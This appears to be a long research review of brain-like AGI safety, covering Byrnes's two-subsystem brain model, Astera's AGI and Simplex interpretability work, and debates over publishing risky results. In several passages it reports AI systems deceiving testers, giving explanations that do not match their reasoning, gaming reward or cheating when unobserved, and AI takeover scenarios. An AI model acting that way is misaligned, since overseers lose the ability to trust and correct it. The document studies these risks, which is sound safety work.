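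The best recent evidence for the two-part division comes from catalogues of cells in the mouse brain. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of distinct types. The cortex and cerebellum have enormous numbers of neurons but relatively few types, repeated with small variations, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types for their size. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system grows by repeating the same parts, while a system of inborn drives needs a different part for every job.

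Their interpretation is not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The cell counts are more secure because they come from large published catalogues. The counts fit Byrnes's model, but they also fit others. The brainstem runs swallowing, breathing and many other reflexes, which could require many cell types whether or not the cortex learns from scratch. Evolution could also have stored inborn knowledge in the connections between cortical cells of the same type, which a count of types would miss.

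Chen and Macosko also cite cases in which doctors electrically stimulated patients' midbrain or hypothalamus and produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases support Byrnes's view that the Steering Subsystem is involved in feelings more complicated than hunger, but they don't show that the feelings originate there, since the stimulation could also have affected connected regions.

People who accept the division can disagree about what it means for safety. Hawkins has a similar two-part picture of the brain but does not expect catastrophic accidents from AGI. Byrnes agrees that a cortex on its own would have no drives, but says it would not do much either. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Atari games. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. Anyone who wants an AGI to act has to give it some source of motivation,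 and so still faces the difficulty of choosing one.

### Will AGI come from language models?

Many machine learning researchers think Byrnes is preparing for the wrong kind of AI. As Asterisk's essay explains, they expect large enough LLMs to reach general intelligence without learning continuously or having a separate model of the world. If they are right, his account of the brain would be of little use for AI safety. *My research agenda and work*, by another alignment researcher, takes a position in between, predicting that developers will add continuous learning and better planning to LLMs. It says this will probably produce the first AI capable of taking over, though something closer to Byrnes's scenario could still come first.

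Byrnes's cautious argument for working on brain-like AGI is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so some researchers should prepare for this kind, which gets far less attention than LLMs. His bolder argument is that LLMs will stop improving before they reach AGI. By AGI he means a system capable enough to write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help at any point. In January 2026 he thought LLMs fell "comically short" of this.

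His cautious argument is better because it doesn't require him to predict when a technology will stall. In December 2025, he conceded that LLMs had not reached a plateau. He has given a rough forecast of 5 to 25 years for superintelligent brain-like AGI, while joking that it might take more than 25 or less than 5. Hardly any outcome could prove that forecast wrong, so it does little to help decide how much effort to devote to his scenario.

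A related objection is that today's chatbots are already fairly well behaved. If someone asks a coding assistant to remove the memory leaks from a file, it will usually repair the code rather than delete the whole file, even though an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes accepts this but attributes it to imitation. An LLM gets most of its abilities by learning to predict what people write, so it picks up many of their ordinary ways of doing things. An AI that discovers its own methods by pursuing reward lacks this protection. But he also thinks an AI that mainly imitates people will struggle to go far beyond what they already know.

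The amount of reinforcement learning in LLMs therefore matters. If developers rely on it more, the advantage of imitation should shrink, and Byrnes's work on reward functions would apply to LLMs too. In July 2026 he was still arguing that imitation provides most of LLMs' power. He calls LLMs off-topic for his series but has had to discuss them in more and more places. Several of his 2026 posts are about them.

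Other researchers have told him that developers could keep a brain-like AGI safe by reading its thoughts, a field called interpretability. Byrnes supports the research but gives several reasons not to depend on it:

- Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, such as what a charming salesperson knows about people.
- If understanding one idea takes careful study, nobody will have time to understand millions.
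- The AGI would keep changing as it learned, so developers would have to keep stopping it to look again.
- A careless competitor that never stopped its AGIs would get ahead.

The last two objections are the most serious for a brain-like design. Better tools might read millions of ideas automatically, but a reading made today may be out of date next month. Interpretability would still be useful if it helped developers catch a bad motive early enough to correct it.

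### What experiments have tested

Experiments support some parts of the brain model beyond the division into two subsystems. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and practise until their own matches it. Their dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond according to whether a note came closer to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses this correction. The reward signals therefore depend on a learned memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's model requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which suggests that even a small brain can train many separate predictors.

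Researchers have also found circuits in rats that respond to tickling, and hypothalamic circuits that make isolated mice seek company. These findings make it plausible that social drives are partly inborn, but they do not show that human laughter at a joke, or compassion for a friend, depends on Thought Assessors. Asterisk's essay, although sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and estimates that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

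The alignment proposals have had no comparable test. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so nobody can check whether it would keep the desires its developers gave it, or whether human-like instincts would make it kind. Researchers could still test parts of the argument on smaller systems. For example, they could train two planning agents on the same task, reward one only for its visible behaviour and the other partly for what it considers doing, and compare how often each cheats when unobserved. Obelisk was training small planning agents at the same institute, but it doesn't seem to have published an experiment like this. Byrnes's plan for 2026 included writing candidate reward functions and training environments as pseudocode, and working out which parts people could test before an AGI exists.

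## How did Astera's AGI and safety work change in 2026?

On 25 February 2026 Jed McCaleb put Dileep George in charge of Astera's AGI lab. George had been working at Google DeepMind on agents with memory and planning. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, joined as research lead. McCaleb committed more than $1 billion to the work over the next decade, a hundred times what Marek Rosa first put into GoodAI. He did not say how much of it would go to safety. He called the lab Astera's "AGI division" and did not use the name Obelisk.

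George had already co-founded two companies that drew on neuroscience. At Numenta, he and Jeff Hawkins developed a theory of how the neocortex learns. At Vicarious, which Google's parent company later bought, he became known for software that learned from few examples to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated visitors.

According to *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article copied on QOSHE, George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year, compared with four at Obelisk in March 2025. He preferred a philanthropist's money to investors' because a startup has to worry about its next demo and funding round. In September 2026, Astera still listed him as Head of AI Research.

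The neuroscientist Doris Tsao joined in December 2025 as chief scientist for neuroscience, with a separate budget of more than $600 million over ten years. She was previously a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and is known for working out how the primate brain recognises faces. She is pursuing the idea, which Astera calls a hypothesis, that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as people build sentences from words.

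Tsao's team plans to record the activity of many neurons, work out what the patterns encode, and then try to produce those patterns itself. If the team knew the patterns for "apple" and "on the left", it should be able to make an animal see an apple on its left when there is none. This is a demanding test, because a wrong theory would probably produce the wrong experience or none at all. But a mouse cannot describe what it sees, so the team would have to judge from its behaviour. In March 2026 the scientists were preparing to fit mice with small brain implants and record from them in a maze. They planned to move on to monkeys and even people.

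### World models with hidden causes

Obelisk's grid-world agent rehearsed its moves in a world model. Lázaro-Gredilla's job is to develop world models that use "hierarchical latent variables". A latent variable is something the AI cannot observe directly but can infer from its effects, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. In a hierarchy, some of these variables are more general than others and usually change more slowly.

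For a cleaning robot, a high-level variable might be how much of the kitchen is finished, and a lower-level one might be how much grip its left wheel has on a wet floor. The robot could plan an afternoon's work using only the high-level variables, deciding to finish the kitchen, refill the bucket and start on the hall. It would work out the wheel movements when it got to them.

This could make long plans much more reliable. Suppose the robot predicts each small movement correctly 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of predicting a thousand movements in a row without a mistake. If it instead predicts ten large steps, each with 99% reliability, the chance is 90%. Obelisk's grid-world agent did not get this benefit, because it planned one small move at a time.

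*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes an example from outside Astera, a robot with slow and fast hidden states. Its designers expected the slow states to represent the overall progress of a task, such as where the balls and the lid were, and the fast ones to represent momentary details. Ideally, each of the robot's "abstract actions" would be a meaningful step, such as moving a ball from a dish to a pan.

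George hopes that brain-inspired designs will be more transparent and controllable than today's AI. A hierarchy could help, since ten large steps are easier to check than a thousand small ones. But a network learns its latent variables from data, and they may not mean what its designers think. For example, a variable that seems to represent "the kitchen is clean" might really represent "the camera sees no dirt", which is also true when the robot faces a blank wall in a dirty kitchen.

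Vicarious, George's earlier company, provides only limited evidence of his views on risk. Its website promised industrial safety, which usually means preventing accidents at work, not making sure that a very capable AI has good goals.

### "More naturally aligned"

In the February announcement, McCaleb wrote that nobody yet knows how to build AI whose goals stay aligned with human values when circumstances change. He also wrote that biological principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Astera had made almost the same claim for Tsao's programme two months earlier.

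An AI could perceive the world as people do without wanting what they want. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim very well, which makes him more dangerous. In Byrnes's account of the brain, learned knowledge and inborn drives come from different parts, so engineers could copy the part that learns without the part that supplies the drives. The resulting AI might see a kitchen much as a person does but care only about its reward button.

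The research problems in McCaleb's announcement are mostly about learning: adapting to change, working out which actions earned a reward, and organising memory. None is about what the reward should be, although McCaleb told Forbes that motivation is one of the things transformers, the networks behind LLMs, still lack. Adding motivation would make an AI more capable, but safer only if the motives were good.

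Similar perception could still help with alignment. A robot is easier to instruct if it divides the world into floors, dirt and furniture as its owner does. Paul Riechers, a physicist who works on AI safety with Astera's support, worried in an interview with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that people may struggle to reach shared goals with AI if different kinds of intelligence understand the world in incompatible ways. Shared ideas may therefore be necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

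An AI may develop ideas like ours without a brain-inspired design. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that when LLMs successfully infer hidden variables, their internal activity forms patterns resembling those reported in the human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Engineers did not design these models to work like a brain. The resemblance doesn't show whether LLMs have human goals.

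McCaleb's other safety argument is that people are more likely to understand an AI that works like a brain than an "abstract mathematical thing" that ends up alien. The argument has some support, since people predict one another's behaviour without knowing any neuroscience, but those predictions rely partly on having similar motives. Astera is spending $600 million on Tsao's programme because scientists do not understand the brain's inner workings. They can inspect every number in an artificial network, which they cannot do with a living brain. Brain-like AI might prove easier to understand, but mainly if Tsao's research succeeds.

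Astera's *AI Safety* keeps to the institute's more careful position from 2025, which leaves open whether brain-like AI is safer. *Neuro & AGI* gives a stronger warning, saying there is "a real risk" that AI could destroy what people care about. It also says that humans will have to change over the next few decades to remain relevant, and that Astera wants to help them do so.

### Simplex

Astera's largest effort to make AI safer by understanding intelligence is Simplex, a research group that Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded in 2024. Riechers had studied the limits of prediction in physics. He spent five years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Shai is a neuroscientist who trained rats to perform tasks and recorded the activity of their neurons. He turned to AI after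 ChatGPT came out, because his intuitions about intelligence had not prepared him for what it could do.

Simplex seems to have joined Astera between August 2025 and February 2026. Mahalingam's August interview described it as an Astera grantee, but by February its founders listed both Simplex and Astera as affiliations. That spring, Astera advertised jobs at Simplex. The group also has other supporters, including the UK AI Security Institute, whose grant came from a programme that OpenAI funded, so OpenAI's money helps to pay for safety research at Astera, another AGI developer.

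Simplex works on interpretability. Riechers justified the work on practical grounds, saying that some models behave deceptively when people test them, or explain their answers in ways that do not match how they reached them. Simplex first calculates what should be inside a network and then looks for it, whereas most interpretability researchers look inside first and then try to make sense of what they find.

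### How to track a hidden state

An LLM learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Simplex's theory concerns what any system has to keep track of to do this well. For example, a machine might print an endless string of 0s and 1s while cycling through three states. It prints 0 in the first state, 1 in the second, and either with equal probability in the third. Someone reading the printout can't see which state the machine is in but can work out how likely each one is. Simplex calls this set of probabilities a "belief state".

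At the start each state has a probability of 1/3. If the machine then prints a 1, the reader can update these probabilities as follows:

1. The first state never prints 1, so the machine was not in it.
2. The second state always prints 1. The chance that the machine was there and printed 1 is 1/3, and it would now have moved to the third state.
3. The third state prints 1 half the time. The chance that the machine was there and printed 1 is 1/6, and it would now be back in the first state.
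4. The total chance of a 1 was 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Dividing by this total gives 1/3 for the first state, 0 for the second and 2/3 for the third.

The general rule is

new beliefs = *ηT* / (sum of the entries of *ηT*)

where *η* is the list of old beliefs. *T* is a table of the chances that each state prints the token in question and moves to each other state. The next table gives the results for several short printouts.

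| Printed so far | First state | Second state | Third state | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In three of these cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the forecasts for the digit after that are very different. Someone who remembered only "50%" would lose information that helps predict that later digit. Simplex therefore expects a network to distinguish these cases, even if it is trained only to predict the next token.

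Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. After the machine outputs its first 1, the point moves from the centre to an edge of the triangle, two-thirds of the way from the first state's corner to the third's. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex. Each source of tokens produces its own pattern of points, so researchers can calculate the pattern and then look for it inside a network.

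### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this on a small transformer in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained it on letters from an artificial source with three hidden states, each with its own letter. The source stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits the current state's letter 85% of the time. Because the letter sometimes doesn't match the state, an observer can never be sure which state the source is in. The observer's possible beliefs about the state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

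The network received only the letters. For each letter, it produced 64 numbers in its residual stream, the running record that its layers read and add to. The researchers used linear regression to find a single formula for converting these 64 numbers into the three correct probabilities. The formula reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

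A formula that combines 64 numbers might fit by luck, so the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where it did about as well. When they paired the network's numbers with the wrong beliefs, the fractal disappeared and every point collapsed towards the centre of the triangle. The pattern also became clearer during training as the network's predictions improved.

The team could not tell from this source whether the network stored more than its next-letter forecast, because each forecast corresponds to exactly one belief state. They therefore used a second source, which emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a forecast. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match),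 but matched the distances between forecasts much less well (0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

The experiment showed that the information was in the network but not that the network used it. The sources also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Real language would have far more possible hidden states than an LLM has numbers in its residual stream, so Shai and colleagues expected a large model to need some form of compression.

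### Results from 2025

In July 2025 Simplex summarised three further projects. One addressed the puzzle that an ideal reader updates its beliefs one token at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism looks back at many earlier tokens at once. Simplex calculated what an observer would believe if it could only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The result was a distorted version of the fractal, and the researchers found roughly that version in the network just after its first attention step.

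Another project trained networks on tosses of 29 coins, ranging from one that nearly always lands tails to one that nearly always lands heads. If such a network is then shown a fair coin landing heads, it should put the chance of another head at about 66% rather than the true 50%, because the first head is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads. Its forecasts should therefore get worse before they get better, and in the experiments they did. Similar reasoning may explain why a few examples in a prompt help a chatbot, since they narrow down the kind of text it is processing.

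The remaining project concerned data that a single quantum bit could generate but an ordinary hidden-state machine would need infinitely many states to produce. Networks trained on this data learned the more compact quantum description. The networks still ran as ordinary programs on ordinary computers, and quantum theory only gave a shorter description of their internal states.

### From toy networks to language models

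In February 2026 Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, returned to the problem of compression. They combined five independent hidden processes, each with a belief state of three numbers, and gave a transformer tokens that mixed all five. Tracking every combination would take

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 242

dimensions, because the last number follows from the others. Tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

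After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas tracking every combination would have required 135. The network had separated the five processes even though the data did not label them. The researchers then added noise, so that keeping the processes separate made predictions less accurate. The network still separated them early in training and used more dimensions only later.

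If large models also separate information this way, researchers could study or change one part of an AI's picture of the world without understanding all of it. But these networks were small and the data was artificial. Belief states and forecasts also corresponded exactly for each process, so the experiment showed that the network separates its information but did not show that it stores more than it needs to predict the next token.

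*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Riechers and Shai, provides better evidence about LLMs. The team gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, most of which it had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Simple formulas could recover the correct beliefs from the models' internal activity after that point, with an R² of between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

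The researchers also altered the part of a model's activity that represented its belief state so that it represented a different one, and the model's forecast generally changed to match. Inserting a random belief state did not move the forecast towards the same target. This is the causal evidence that the 2024 experiment lacked, but it is incomplete, because a belief state includes the information for the next forecast, and that information alone might have caused the effect. The team also chose sources that the models could predict well, and the smallest model's results were weaker.

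The main model's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a simple rule that uses only the last three to five letters, but its internal activity contained enough information for more accurate forecasts. This result is particularly relevant to safety because it means that an AI's answers may reveal less than its internal state does.

Strings of random letters, like those in the 2024 experiment, are also very different from ordinary writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a network that tracks beliefs in a toy language might not do so in a natural one. It hides an artificial variable with eight states in realistic text, so that researchers still know what the correct beliefs should be.

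With a scholarship from Simplex, Levinson searched for belief states in ordinary text (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). He looked for triangles and similar shapes in the activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B and picked 13 groups of features for closer study. If a group represents a real belief state, position within its shape should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three randomly assembled control groups did.

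Three controls are too few to prove much, because all three would fail about 29% of the time if chance decided which five of the 16 groups passed. The group with the best combined evidence seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls his findings preliminary.

According to Astera's safety page, Simplex is now applying its methods to frontier systems and beginning to connect them with neuroscience. The largest model in the September 2026 experiments had about 9 billion parameters, which is far from the frontier. Simplex does not seem to have published a test on brain recordings. Tsao's work would be a natural place for such a test, because she has described a geometric code that the brain uses to represent objects.

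Better knowledge of these patterns could also speed up capabilities research. A reader of Simplex's July 2025 summary asked whether the work would contribute more to safety or to capabilities. The study that compared LLMs with the hippocampus gives some reason for concern, because reasoning that carried over to new cases became 2.7 times as common when the researchers shaped the patterns in a model's higher layers.

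### What an AI believes and what it wants

Simplex studies how people can read an AI's internal states, while Byrnes studies what reward would give an AI good motives. Suppose two cleaning robots both estimate a 90% chance that their owner is out. One keeps mopping and the other stops, because they want different things. Someone who could read only their estimates would not see this difference. Simplex's experiments so far have studied prediction. An AI's motives must also be somewhere in its network, but there is no reason to expect them to form the same patterns as its beliefs about the world.

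Byrnes's proposals depend on being able to interpret a network. For "controlled AGI", developers would have to find an idea in the network before they could make the AI value it. They would also need to test whether a reward function had worked. Balcells and colleagues changed the beliefs of LLMs. If developers could similarly find and change a robot's estimate of whether its owner is at home, they could test whether it keeps mopping when it believes nobody is watching.

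## What rules did these projects set for publishing results and code?

When a developer publishes how its AI works, careless rivals can read the explanation as easily as safety researchers can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model behind GoodAI's workshops, examined this problem in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He concludes that the value of openness depends on what a developer shares and when.

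### Bostrom on openness

Copying code costs almost nothing, so publishing it lets many more people use it. Publishing also makes it harder for one small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom thinks outside scrutiny may help safety more than performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about safety. For example, a team will notice if its robot cannot climb stairs, but might never find out that the robot would misbehave only when nobody was watching.

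The main danger of openness is that it shrinks the leading developer's advantage. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Bostrom imagines a developer that has finished its AI but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a nine-month lead, the developer can do this work and still be first, but if published code has cut the lead to two months, it has to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs much more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a large lead can use the safe one and stay ahead.

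Bostrom doubts some people's hope that a close race would at least produce many AIs that keep one another in check. Developers who share code will tend to build similar AIs, which may all have the same flaw.

Publishing makes little difference if dangerous AI is still far off, because most of what a developer publishes today will have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but rivals who know this have no reason to treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits of AGI.

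Bostrom's conclusions differ for code, science, safety methods and goals:

| What a developer shares | Example for a cleaning robot | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that runs the robot | Spreads benefits but tightens a race; less risky early than late |
| Science | An explanation of how the robot learns a new room so quickly | Same as for code |
| Safety methods | A test of whether the robot behaves well when nobody is watching | Good, if it gives away little code or science |
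| Goals | What the developer plans to do with its robots, and who controls the company | Generally good, because it can build trust |

He is less sure about reports of progress. They help governments and the public prepare, but they can also make a race worse. In the race model, teams take more risks when they can see one another's capability.

### GoodAI's plans to share its work

GoodAI shared code from the start by giving away Brain Simulator. In November 2016 it also shared its science and goals in two documents, which Rosa (2016) presented in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*. The framework set out how GoodAI understood intelligence and how to test for it. The roadmap listed, in order, the skills an AI would need to reach human level. Each skill was an open research problem that GoodAI's staff, other research groups or hobbyists could work on. Rosa hoped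 that publishing the documents would "increase transparency and cooperation".

Publishing the roadmap let rivals see what GoodAI was trying to build, which Bostrom would generally welcome. But it also invited everyone to help solve the technical problems, whether or not they cared about safety. This fits badly with Rosa's later argument for reaching AGI before "some villain", since a villain could download the roadmap too. The danger was small in 2016, when the documents were early drafts and AGI seemed distant. It would have grown if GoodAI had begun to solve the problems on its list. The company does not seem to have said when it would stop sharing.

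GoodAI also planned to publish the entries to its AI-race competition under an open licence, with the entrants' names. Most such proposals concern agreements and institutions, so publishing them reveals nothing about how to build an AGI. But some could lose their value once published. For example, if an agreement relies on surprise inspections, publishing what the inspectors look for would help a company cheat.

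At the Prague workshop in May 2017, Afanasjeva and colleagues proposed that safety research should be open, free and available anonymously, as a kind of "AI safety helpline". A developer could ask for help without revealing its name or what it was working on, so it need not fear losing its competitive edge.

This is a good answer to Bostrom's worry that sharing safety methods might lead to sharing code and science. The developer would get advice while revealing almost nothing about its AI to rivals. A company that thought its robot was gaming its reward could ask about known remedies without alerting competitors or investors.

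A helpline would be limited because good advice often depends on the details of the caller's system. Bostrom raises the possibility that developers can only invent part of a control method once the rest of the AI exists, because the method has to fit that particular system. A helpline could do little for a caller who refused to describe the system. Its staff also couldn't warn anyone if a caller seemed about to deploy something dangerous, since they would not know who was calling. A helpline would be most useful for common problems with published solutions. GoodAI does not seem to have set one up.

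By the Tokyo workshop that October, GoodAI was more openly unsure about transparency. Rosa and colleagues recommended that developers be as transparent as possible about their roadmaps and motives, because those who are open about their values and act consistently are more likely to form lasting alliances. But their unanswered questions included "What level of transparency is optimal", how openly to publish "solutions" to the race, and how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target. The risk of becoming a target is a reason not to announce progress. GoodAI never seems to have answered these questions with a written rule for what to hold back.

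### Three statements from Astera

Astera has said more than GoodAI about holding results back. In May 2025, Astera said Obelisk did not need to publish results. It also called openness "a pillar" of its philosophy but promised to "carefully consider the safety implications before releasing source code or publishing results".

Only the promise is about safety. Freedom from publishing, like freedom from fundraising, was meant to let researchers take a long view. A lab that doesn't have to publish may keep quiet because a result is dangerous, but also because an experiment failed or nobody had time to write it up.

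McCaleb put much more weight on sharing when he announced Dileep George's appointment on 25 February 2026. He wrote that the AGI work would follow Astera's commitment to open science, because he thought the field would get further if many groups shared the work instead of "locking insights away". He mentioned no exception for dangerous results.

By July 2026, Astera was again promising to "carefully evaluate the implications of releasing code or publishing results". The new wording leaves out the word "before", which may only be an editor's choice. But it matters whether the evaluation comes before the release, because Astera can't recall code that others have copied.

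The three statements are compatible if Astera normally publishes and makes exceptions for dangerous results. If George's team found a way for an agent to keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, researchers could use it to build better robots, but a careless company could use it to build an AI that changes after its safety tests. Astera would have a reason to publish under McCaleb's statement and a reason to wait under the promise on the safety page. It gives no criteria for choosing, and doesn't say who would decide or whether anyone outside the research team would have to agree.

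Astera can be much more specific when it wants researchers to publish. In July 2026 it launched the Hidden Science Competition, which offered $10,000 awards to life scientists at about the end of their doctorates who would release useful work that had never been published. As Astera explains, each applicant needed a signed letter from an adviser approving publication. Two named reviewers, Steven Moss and Astera's co-founder Seemay Chou, scored the proposals on five criteria:

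- overall quality
- why the researcher had originally produced the data, result or tool
- its value to other researchers
- why it had gone unpublished
- whether the plan for publishing it was reasonable and fitted Astera's Open Science Policy.

Astera funded all ten eligible applicants. None of the five criteria is about possible harm, so these rules could not serve as a safety review for AGI research. The omission is understandable for projects on leaf measurements or swarming locusts.

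The competition also provided some evidence in favor of openness. One winner, Riley Leff, had measured how plants respond to light and carbon dioxide. While preparing his data for release, he found that some of the plants he thought were opening their pores were not. His instrument had been adjusting itself between measurements. He changed his claims before anyone else relied on them. Similarly, a safety research team that keeps a test of its AI private may never do the checking that would reveal the test's faults.

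Astera does not seem to have reported withholding any result because it was dangerous, but it may have done so without announcing it, since a lab might not want to draw attention to such a result. Nor has Astera explained whether it kept back the code for Fluid, Obelisk's 2024 prototype, because it was risky, unfinished or unsuccessful. Astera could partly answer these questions by publishing how many results it reviewed each year and how many it withheld, without describing them.

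Astera's plan to find out which routes to AGI are safer also contains a conflict. If a brain-like design proved dangerous, Astera would need to share enough evidence to convince other developers. The evidence might include how the design works and how capable it is, which is what a reckless developer would want to know. Astera might have to show the full evidence to a few trusted outsiders and publish only their verdict.

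### What Byrnes publishes

Byrnes shares most of his work publicly. In September 2025, he listed about 90 public posts as highlights, and he published at least two more posts in August 2026. The list includes posts that aren't about inborn drives, such as "My computational framework for the brain" from 2020.

A reader who admired Byrnes's posts about the neocortex asked whether he had considered keeping parts of the research private. The reader feared that explaining how the brain works might bring AGI closer.

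Byrnes has described obscure theoretical neuroscience as the AI work most dangerous to publish. Its models often do nothing impressive, but he is confident that fully understanding the brain would be enough to build transformative AI. In his view, each discovery brings people closer to that understanding, and the last few could suddenly make all the earlier ones useful.

If he is right, the kind of review Astera promises could miss the most important cases. Reviewers would probably notice an agent that could hack computers or run a business, but they might approve a paper on how one layer of the cortex learns, because the paper's model could only predict where a ball will land.

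Byrnes has suggested asking whether capabilities researchers would discover and publish an idea anyway before transformative AI arrives. If so, he thinks it may be better to keep quiet and work on something else. Safety researchers would eventually have the idea anyway, and publishing it early would give everyone else the same head start it gives them. People often take the opposite view, that an idea is harmless to publish if somebody else is about to publish it.

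This test is hard to apply, because nobody knows what other researchers will discover or how soon. Byrnes also has a personal interest in the answer because, like any researcher, he may want credit for an idea or comments on it. He does not seem to have published a list of subjects he avoids, so outsiders cannot tell how much he has kept back.

Byrnes sometimes leaves out detail for reasons other than secrecy. The 2026 revision of *Two subsystems* describes the architecture of the brain's learning networks in one paragraph, which he calls unhelpfully vague. He says the subject is mostly irrelevant to his series.

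### Steering before learning

Byrnes relies less on secrecy than on choosing what to study. This is a form of differential development, which means speeding up knowledge that makes AI safer relative to knowledge that makes it more capable. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, applies the idea to neuroscience. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once scientists understand the algorithms of the Learning Subsystem, somebody will start building superhuman AGI almost immediately.
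2. If scientists do not yet understand the Steering Subsystem by then, developers will have no idea how to give such an AGI the drives behind compassion and morality.
3. Scientists should therefore try to understand steering first, ideally long before they understand learning.

Byrnes thinks neuroscience is moving in the opposite order, because nearly all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions. When they do look at the Steering Subsystem, they mostly ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas Byrnes wants to know how the brain decides what to reward. He expects this question to be harder to answer because the hypothalamus and brainstem contain so many different circuits.

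This plan is better than silence alone. If Byrnes stopped writing about the cortex, thousands of other scientists would still study it. Far fewer people study where social drives come from, so one more researcher could make a real difference there.

The plan also gives Byrnes a reason to support connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. He expects detailed maps to help much more with steering than with learning. A map of an adult's cortex mostly shows what that person has learned, stored as strengthened or weakened connections, and reveals much less about the algorithm that changed them. In the hypothalamus, by contrast, much of the wiring is the inborn mechanism that he wants to understand.

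Maps could also help with whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. An emulation of a kind person might be safer than an AGI with unfamiliar motives. Byrnes used to think developers would almost certainly build some other AGI first, but a complete map of a human brain might make it a close contest. But if engineers learned to copy the cortex accurately before the inborn drives, the emulation might be as clever as the original person and lack whatever had made that person safe.

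*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* offers some support by allowing that connectomics could be an exception, because mapping connections need not involve reverse-engineering the learning algorithm. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a policy case for the maps. They complain that existing partial maps omit the deep-brain structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They also argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings changes its outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. Adam Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

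Brain maps may arrive too late to help. Byrnes had the impression that it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton laboratory that had mapped a fruit fly's brain replied that this was too optimistic. Even a mouse brain might take about a decade, partly because people still had to check the computer's tracing by hand. The engineer expected AGI to come first by some other route. Faster automatic checking could change this estimate, but scientists would still have to work out what the mapped circuits do and test their explanations.

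A more basic objection is that steering and learning are hard to separate. Byrnes concedes part of this himself. He thinks some functions of the Steering Subsystem are probably essential for intelligence:

- a drive for curiosity, without which a young learner might not explore
- a drive to pay attention to things such as faces and speech, without which it might spend forever studying patterns in clouds
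- signals that help to set up the learning networks.

Working out how the brain does these things could help developers build a more capable AGI. A researcher who starts studying a circuit in the hypothalamus may not know whether it supports kindness or curiosity. The social instincts also depend on learning. To explain how Anna could feel bad about Tom's broken arm, Byrnes had to describe how her brain learns to predict its own reactions, and a developer could try to copy that mechanism for other purposes.

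He replies that social instincts, at least, are not necessary for intelligence. High-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and still understand the world well. This suggests that an AGI could be very capable without human-like kindness, and that explaining kindness would not by itself enable anyone to build such an AGI. He also points out that machine learning researchers already use artificial curiosity, for example to win the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so writing about curiosity in general terms gives away little.

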